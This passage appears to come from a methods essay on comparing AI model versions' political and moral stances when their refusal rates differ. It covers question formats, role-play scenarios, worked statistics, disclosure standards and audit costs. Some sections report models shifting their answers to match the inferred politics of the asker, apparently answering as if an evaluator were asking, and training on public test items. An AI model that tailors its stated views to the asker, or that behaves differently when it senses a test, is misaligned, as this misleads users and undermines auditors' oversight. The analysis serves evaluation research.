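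Graded ratings were steadier. Changing the rating scale, its direction or the wording typically shifted a model's stance on a dilemma by 0.10 to 0.21, where stances range from −1 to +1. Ratings can also raise the response rate. On the two veterinary dilemmas, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off gave usable answers to 38% of rating questions, 29% of yes/no questions and 19% of A/B questions. Ratings don't always have this effect, however, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite objected to numeric scales.

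For the open question, Huang asked the model to state the single course of action it would take, without using yes, no or a letter, and had two judge models code the replies. Across the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, the coded stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded ones, with a range of 0.77 to 0.94 over the 21 configurations tested. The stances from balanced pairs of yes/no questions correlated equally well with the coded ones. This is good evidence that the dilemmas have a stable underlying order despite the format effects.

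However, two formats can be correlated and still give different averages. If open answers shifted a model's stance on every dilemma by the same amount, the correlation wouldn't change. Sonnet 4.5's average stance was +0.06 from ratings and −0.14 from balanced yes/no questions. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but an evaluator who used ratings for one version and yes/no questions for the next could easily report that difference as a change in values.

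The models also rarely refused these 18 dilemmas. In 22 of the 23 configurations, more than 99% of the graded questions got a usable rating. The agreement between formats therefore comes from questions the models usually answer, and it may not hold for questions they refuse.

The judge model can also refuse to code a reply. Claude Opus, one of the two judges, declined to code 294 replies, all on the veterinary dilemmas. The GPT judge coded the same replies and classified 291 as choosing the cost–benefit course. An evaluator who relied on Opus alone would have lost these answers, almost all of them from one side.

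### Role-play and decision scenarios

Another way to draw out a stance is to put the model in a situation where it has to act. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) contains 20 political scenarios, each with four stages of rising pressure. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue. Next, crime drops, but the character gets a warning for a minor infraction. Finally, the system falsely flags the character as a suspect. At each stage, the model describes its private thoughts and then says what it would do.

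Three judge models scored how firmly each response committed to a stance, from 0 for a refusal or no stance to 5 for a strong stance backed by action. Across eight models, the average was 3.08 for direct political questions and 4.47 for the scenarios. The average was highest, at 4.75, in the third stage, which sets a deadline and asks what is non-negotiable. The direct questions asked for responses of the same length, so length alone doesn't explain the scenarios' higher scores.

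It is less clear whether the scenarios change the stance. Khetan and Khetan scored political lean from −100 (right) to +100 (left). As the pressure increased from the first stage of a scenario to the last, the lean moved by only 0.61 points on average. Grok's moved most, by 8.44 points. But the first stage is already role-play, so the result doesn't show that the lean matches that of the same model's answers to direct questions.

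There are reasons to expect a difference. In one scenario, the model has a daughter who captains a sports team and thinks a new rule on gender is unfair. A model that sides with her may be expressing its own view or playing a loyal parent, and Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two. Trait scores also varied more between paraphrases in the later stages, where commitments were firmest.

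### Is it still the same stance?

Suppose a version declines a question whenever a user raises it in conversation, and answers only when told that it must pick a letter. The letter is a genuine output, but users in ordinary conversations would never see it. It may also be a non-attitude of the kind Converse described. If so, there was no settled stance behind the refusal to recover, and the follow-up would measure only how the model behaves when pressed to answer.

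The form of a question can also suggest who is asking it. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 strongly partisan poll questions and varied only how the asker introduced themselves. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the questions. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When the asker claimed to be an academic studying AI, each model's figure changed by at most five points.

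Identifying the asker as an academic may have made so little difference because the models were already answering as if one were asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the responses named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. The paper notes that models' accounts of their own reasoning are weak evidence of what drives their answers. But if the format does signal an evaluator, a forced-choice follow-up may recover the stance a model would state to a pollster and miss the one it would state to a conservative user. For methods that read preferences from a model's internals or intervene on refusal itself, it is also unclear which stance they recover.

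Given this objection, a pressured answer shouldn't be treated as the model's true opinion, but it isn't worthless. Huang points out that models already issue binary verdicts when they screen content or grade other models' outputs. Forced choices are normal in those settings, so they are more relevant there than refusals in a chat window. In conversation, users receive the refusal, and forced answers are rare. An evaluator can therefore defend the follow-up mean as an estimate of the model's stance under a particular instruction.

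### When a follow-up still helps

A follow-up that shifts the model's stated stance can still be useful for comparing versions if both versions get it on every item. Suppose the old version refuses 5% of items, the new one refuses 40%, and the follow-up raises every stance by one point. If the evaluator re-asks only the refused items, the estimated change is too high by 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 points, because more of the new version's answers come from the follow-up. If the evaluator asks both versions every item in the follow-up form, the extra point appears in both averages and cancels.

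The effect of the question's form cancels only if it is the same for both versions, and in Huang's results it differed greatly. With reasoning off, the yes/no bias was −0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and +0.07 for Claude Sonnet 5. If two versions had these biases and perfectly balanced stances, and were asked only whether they approve, the first would say "yes" about 5% of the time and the second about 54%. The evaluator would record a large rise in approval even though the stance had not changed. Also asking whether they oppose, and combining the two answers, would remove this particular error.

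An evaluator can partly check whether the follow-up form shifts answers by also using it on items the version already answered. Suppose the new version's 60 answered items average 5.0 in the original form and 5.6 in the follow-up form. The follow-up form has apparently raised the version's stances by 0.6, so the evaluator might lower the refused items' follow-up mean from 7.0 to 6.4, which lowers the full-set mean from 5.8 to 5.56. This correction assumes that the form affects refused and answered items alike, which is doubtful if the refused items are more finely balanced.

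Even a rough follow-up can help an evaluator judge whether a tipping point is plausible. The new version's refused stances would have to average 7.5 to erase the apparent fall between the two versions. An adjusted follow-up mean of 6.4 leaves a fall of about 0.44 points. For the fall to disappear, the follow-up would have to understate the refused stances by another 1.1 points. An error that large would be harder to believe if several differently worded follow-ups all gave means near 6.4, though they could still share a bias.

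## How should a comparison between versions be designed and reported?

An evaluator has to plan the comparison while both versions are still available, because a developer may withdraw the old one at short notice. The evaluator can calculate worst-case bounds from almost any existing record of answers and refusals, but measuring noise, asking follow-up questions and testing an encouraging prompt all require new queries to both versions.

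### Decisions to make before querying

The evaluator should publicly deposit a dated plan that fixes the estimand, the items, the definition of a refusal and the analysis. Otherwise the evaluator can too easily pick a scoring rule after seeing the result each one gives. In the 200-item example below, dropping refusals gives a fall of 0.83 points, scoring them at the midpoint gives 0.98, and comparing only the items that both versions answer gives 0.10.

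Timoneda registered the systems, topics, scripts, scoring instructions, number of conversations and main estimands before collecting data. The registered rule for choosing models was to take each developer's most recent generally available system. Two dated amendments to the plan, both made before the main analysis, corrected the choice of Mistral model and raised the number of conversations per group from 3 to 50. Timoneda also discloses that the Lee bounds were not in the plan.

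A sensible main estimand is the change on items that all the versions answer, with the response rates reported beside it. The plan also needs a rule for items that a version answers only sometimes. For example, an item might count as answered if the version takes a position in at least five of ten draws. The evaluator can check the result by repeating the analysis with a different threshold.

The list of questions has to stay fixed once querying starts. Replacing refused questions with milder ones would raise the response rate, but the average would then describe a different set of questions.

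### Querying the two versions

Both versions should get the same items in the same weeks, with the same wording, system prompt and reasoning setting. Each draw should start a new conversation. Spreading the draws over a couple of weeks also helps, because ten draws taken on a single afternoon could all fall within a temporary shift like the one Vasilyev found in Claude Opus 5.

Huang's protocol is a good example. Huang ran every request with no tools, no system prompt and a temperature of 1, which leaves some randomness in the replies. The only exception, which Huang disclosed, was a one-line instruction that the two Gemini models needed to produce readable answers.

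Two versions can't always be run with identical settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a benchmark of demographic bias. Anthropic ran it with reasoning off where possible, but some models don't have that option. If a new version lacks a setting that the old one has, the evaluator can run the old version with and without that setting to see how much it matters.

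The test setting can determine whether refusals appear to have changed. Through the API without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of Anthropic's political prompts, compared with 5.1% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. On the public website, which adds a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 refused about as often as earlier models. The API figures are better for isolating a change in the model, while the website figures better describe what users see.

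The evaluator should also run the old version a second time, towards the end of the period. Anthropic warns that results from its even-handedness test may vary between runs by more than the reported confidence intervals suggest. A rerun shows how much the old version's stances and refusals vary when nothing is supposed to have changed.

Published scores for the old version are a poor substitute for querying it again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the August update to that model, says that graders, datasets and policies change over time, so scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones tested at launch. The same product name can also refer to different releases. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was one release in ChatGPT and an earlier one in Codex,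 OpenAI's coding tool.

For every draw, the evaluator should save the full prompt, the raw reply, the time, the exact model identifier, the settings and any error code. With an archive like Timoneda's Grok 3 conversations, a later researcher can relabel the replies from both versions with a better classifier, but any follow-up questions have to be asked before the provider withdraws the model. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can still query it after that.

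### Auditing the classifier for each version

A refusal classifier can work well on one version and badly on the next, as happened with the curved apostrophes. Graders can also disagree about one model more than others. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, its even-handedness scores differed most from Claude Sonnet 4.5's for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one said only that the issue was complex, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked such pairs down. If a new release gives more replies of this kind than the old one, the apparent change will depend partly on the grader.

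People should check a random sample of labels from each version without knowing which version wrote the replies. If they read 300 of the replies labeled as answers for one version and find no refusals, the true share of refusals among all such replies is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by 300). Two people should read each reply, because human judgments vary too. In Anthropic's work on even-handedness, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 agreed with two other models 92% and 94% of the time. The models' higher agreement doesn't prove that they were more accurate, since they may share mistakes.

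### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator gives two versions of a model the same 200 items, with ten draws per item, and scores the stances from 0 to 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each version either answers an item or refuses it.

| | New version answers | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version answers** | 120 items: old mean 6.2, new mean 6.1 | 60 items: old mean 7.9 |
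| **Old version refuses** | 10 items: new mean 4.0 | 10 items: no stance recorded |

The old version answers 180 items, with a mean of (120 × 6.2 + 60 × 7.9) / 180 = 6.77. The new version answers 130, with a mean of (120 × 6.1 + 10 × 4.0) / 130 = 5.94. The mean over answered items has fallen by 0.83.

Most of that fall comes from the change in which items the model answers. The 60 dropped items account for 0.57 of it and the ten added items for 0.16. Different stances on the 120 items that both versions answer account for only 0.10.

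To judge whether 0.10 is more than noise, the evaluator has to decide whether the result is about these particular items or about a larger pool they represent. For a pool, the variance of the average change is

(τ² + ω² / k) / n

where n is the number of items, k is the number of draws per item, τ² is the variance of the true change from item to item, and ω² is the variance of the difference between one draw from each version. If τ and ω are both 1, the standard error is √(1.1 / 120), or about 0.10, and the 95% interval runs from −0.29 to +0.09. For these 120 items alone, τ² drops out and the interval is −0.16 to −0.04. But suppose the rerun of the old version differs from its first run by 0.08 on the same items. A fall of 0.10 is then hardly distinguishable from ordinary variation between runs.

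For the full list, the worst-case bounds are 6.09 to 7.09 for the old version and 3.86 to 7.36 for the new one, so the change is between −3.23 and +1.27.

The tipping point is easier to interpret. If the old version's stances on the 20 items it refused have the same mean as its answers, the new version's stances on the 70 items it refused would have to average 8.3 for the full-set mean not to have fallen. That is plausible, because the old version averaged 7.9 on the 60 of those items it answered. If stances changed only on the 120 items both versions answered, the full-set mean fell by 0.06. But if the new version's stances on the 60 items only the old version answered also fell, from 7.9 to 5.0, the full-set mean fell by 0.93.

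The evaluator could fairly conclude: "The new version took a position on 65% of the items, compared with 90% for the old version. On the 120 items that both versions answered, the new version's average stance was 0.1 lower, which is close to the variation between runs. We can't tell whether its average stance on the full list rose or fell."

The figures don't support the claim that the model's average stance fell by 0.83 points. They also don't show that its values stayed the same and only its refusal policy changed, because nobody observed the new version's stance on the 60 items it stopped answering.

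### A minimum results table

Overall response rates can hide a large change on one topic, so a report should break them down by topic. Here is one way the 200 items might divide.

| Topic | Old response rate | New response rate | Both answer | Only old | Only new | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 90% | 30% | 14 | 31 | 1 | 4 |
| Immigration | 84% | 56% | 23 | 19 | 5 | 3 |
| Taxation | 96% | 90% | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
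| Environment | 90% | 84% | 39 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| All | 90% | 65% | 120 | 60 | 10 | 10 |

Items on taxation and the environment make up half the list but 69% of the items that both versions answered. The small change on those shared items is therefore weak evidence about abortion, where both versions answered only 14 of 50 items.

A second table can hold the results for stance.

| Quantity | Result |
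|---|---|
| Answered means, old and new | 6.77 and 5.94 |
| Change on the 120 common items | −0.10 (95% interval −0.29 to +0.09) |
| Difference between two runs of the old version, same items | 0.08 |
| Worst-case bounds on the full-set change | −3.23 to +1.27 |
| Tipping point | New version's refused stances average 8.3, if the old version's match its answered mean |

These tables don't show whether a version treats users differently. Timoneda proposes that developers publish four more figures for each topic: the share of users who get an answer, how that share varies with the user's politics, how the stance varies with the user's politics, and what a refusal conveys. They would cover a contested topic, a settled one and one with no stakes, and repeat the test at each release.

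### Disclosure rules for surveys

Pollsters already have rules of this kind. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) publishes a code of ethics, and its *Disclosure Standards*, revised in June 2026, set out what researchers must reveal when they release results. AAPOR can censure those who don't comply, including non-members.

AAPOR requires researchers to disclose the exact wording of their questions, any earlier material that might affect the answers, and the dates of data collection. They must also describe any attempts to persuade people who had refused, along with any exclusions or imputed data. If AI coded the responses, they must name the tool, give its decision rules and explain how people checked its output. They must supply enough detail about the outcome of each sampled case for others to calculate response rates, within 30 days of a request. AAPOR also expects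 researchers to make their data available on request, normally within a year of publication.

Nearly all of these AAPOR rules also apply to a model audit. The rule on instructions already mentions chatbots, so in an audit it would cover the system prompt. But AAPOR's required response rates concern people who decline the whole survey, and the standards don't specifically require a refusal rate for each question. Refusals to answer individual questions are the main problem in comparing model versions, so following AAPOR's rules would not be enough.

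### What developers' reports leave out

The table compares AAPOR's rules with the main political-bias reports from two developers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts with different political slants on 100 topics. Anthropic's reports use its paired-prompt test.

| Information | AAPOR's rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question wording | Exact wording | Ten example prompts | All prompts published |
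| Coding instructions | Scheme or decision rules | Simplified outline | Full instructions published |
| Agreement between coders | Any estimates for human coders | No figure | Reported for three AI graders |
| Refusals | Case outcomes, on request | One part of a bias score | Overall rate for each model |
| Refusals by topic | Not required | Not given | Not given |
| Items both versions answered | Not required | Not given | Not given |

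OpenAI found that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower on bias than OpenAI's earlier models. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the earlier models' worst were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. But the grader counts personal political opinions as bias, and counts refusals only when the Model Spec doesn't justify them. A new version could therefore score better simply by replacing its opinions with balanced summaries. GPT-5 improved on every kind of bias measured, including personal opinions, so some of its improvement may have come from this, though OpenAI doesn't say how much.

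Anthropic publishes more, but its overall refusal rates have a similar limitation. The fall from 5.1% to 2.1% for Mythos 5.1 represents about 81 of 2,700 prompts. With an average of 18 prompts per topic, this could mean that Mythos 5.1 became slightly more willing to answer on many topics, or that it went from refusing every prompt to refusing none on four topics. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 is much more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. That could mean fuller arguments, or more replies that describe both sides without taking one.

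The omissions are understandable because neither company designed these tests to measure changes in values. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can calculate the missing figures for any model they can still query. That is harder with OpenAI's August report on GPT-5.6, which includes no test of political bias.

### Cost and access

The 200-item comparison needs 6,000 replies: 2,000 from the new version and 4,000 from two runs of the old one. Two AI judges would add 12,000 short grading requests. Asking both versions every item in a follow-up form would add 4,000 replies and 8,000 gradings, bringing the total to 30,000 requests. This is a fairly small study by current standards. Huang made 1.35 million requests, and Timoneda collected 27,900 scored answers. Timoneda calls the cost of testing one system modest, although the budget limited each group to 50 conversations.

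Human checking may well cost more. If two people each read 300 responses labeled as answers and 100 labeled as refusals from each version, they make 1,600 judgments, or about 27 hours of work at a minute each.

When the budget is limited, adding items usually improves precision more than adding draws per item. With τ and ω both equal to 1, 200 items with ten draws each give a standard error of 0.07, while 100 items with 20 draws each give 0.10. Huang also notes that the many requests gave precise results for each dilemma but did not add more dilemmas.

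However much an outside auditor spends, some replies may not come from the model under test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered in place of Claude Fable 5 on roughly 8% of the firm's tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Substitution is probably rarer on moral questions. Wherever the developer reveals it, an auditor should still record it and treat the item as refused by the newer model.

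Outside auditors also can't see what people ask, so they can't weight test items by how often each subject comes up. OpenAI, which has this data, applied its test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias.

Once the items are public, a developer could train the next version on them, deliberately or not. An auditor who plans to test several releases might keep some items private and publish them after the last test.

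Developers can run tests that outsiders can't. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" variants of its models, which lack the usual safeguards, and gives some external testers access to models without harmlessness training. A developer could give the refused items to such a variant of each version. The answers would be only indirect evidence of the refusing model's stances, because the training that makes it decline may also change them.
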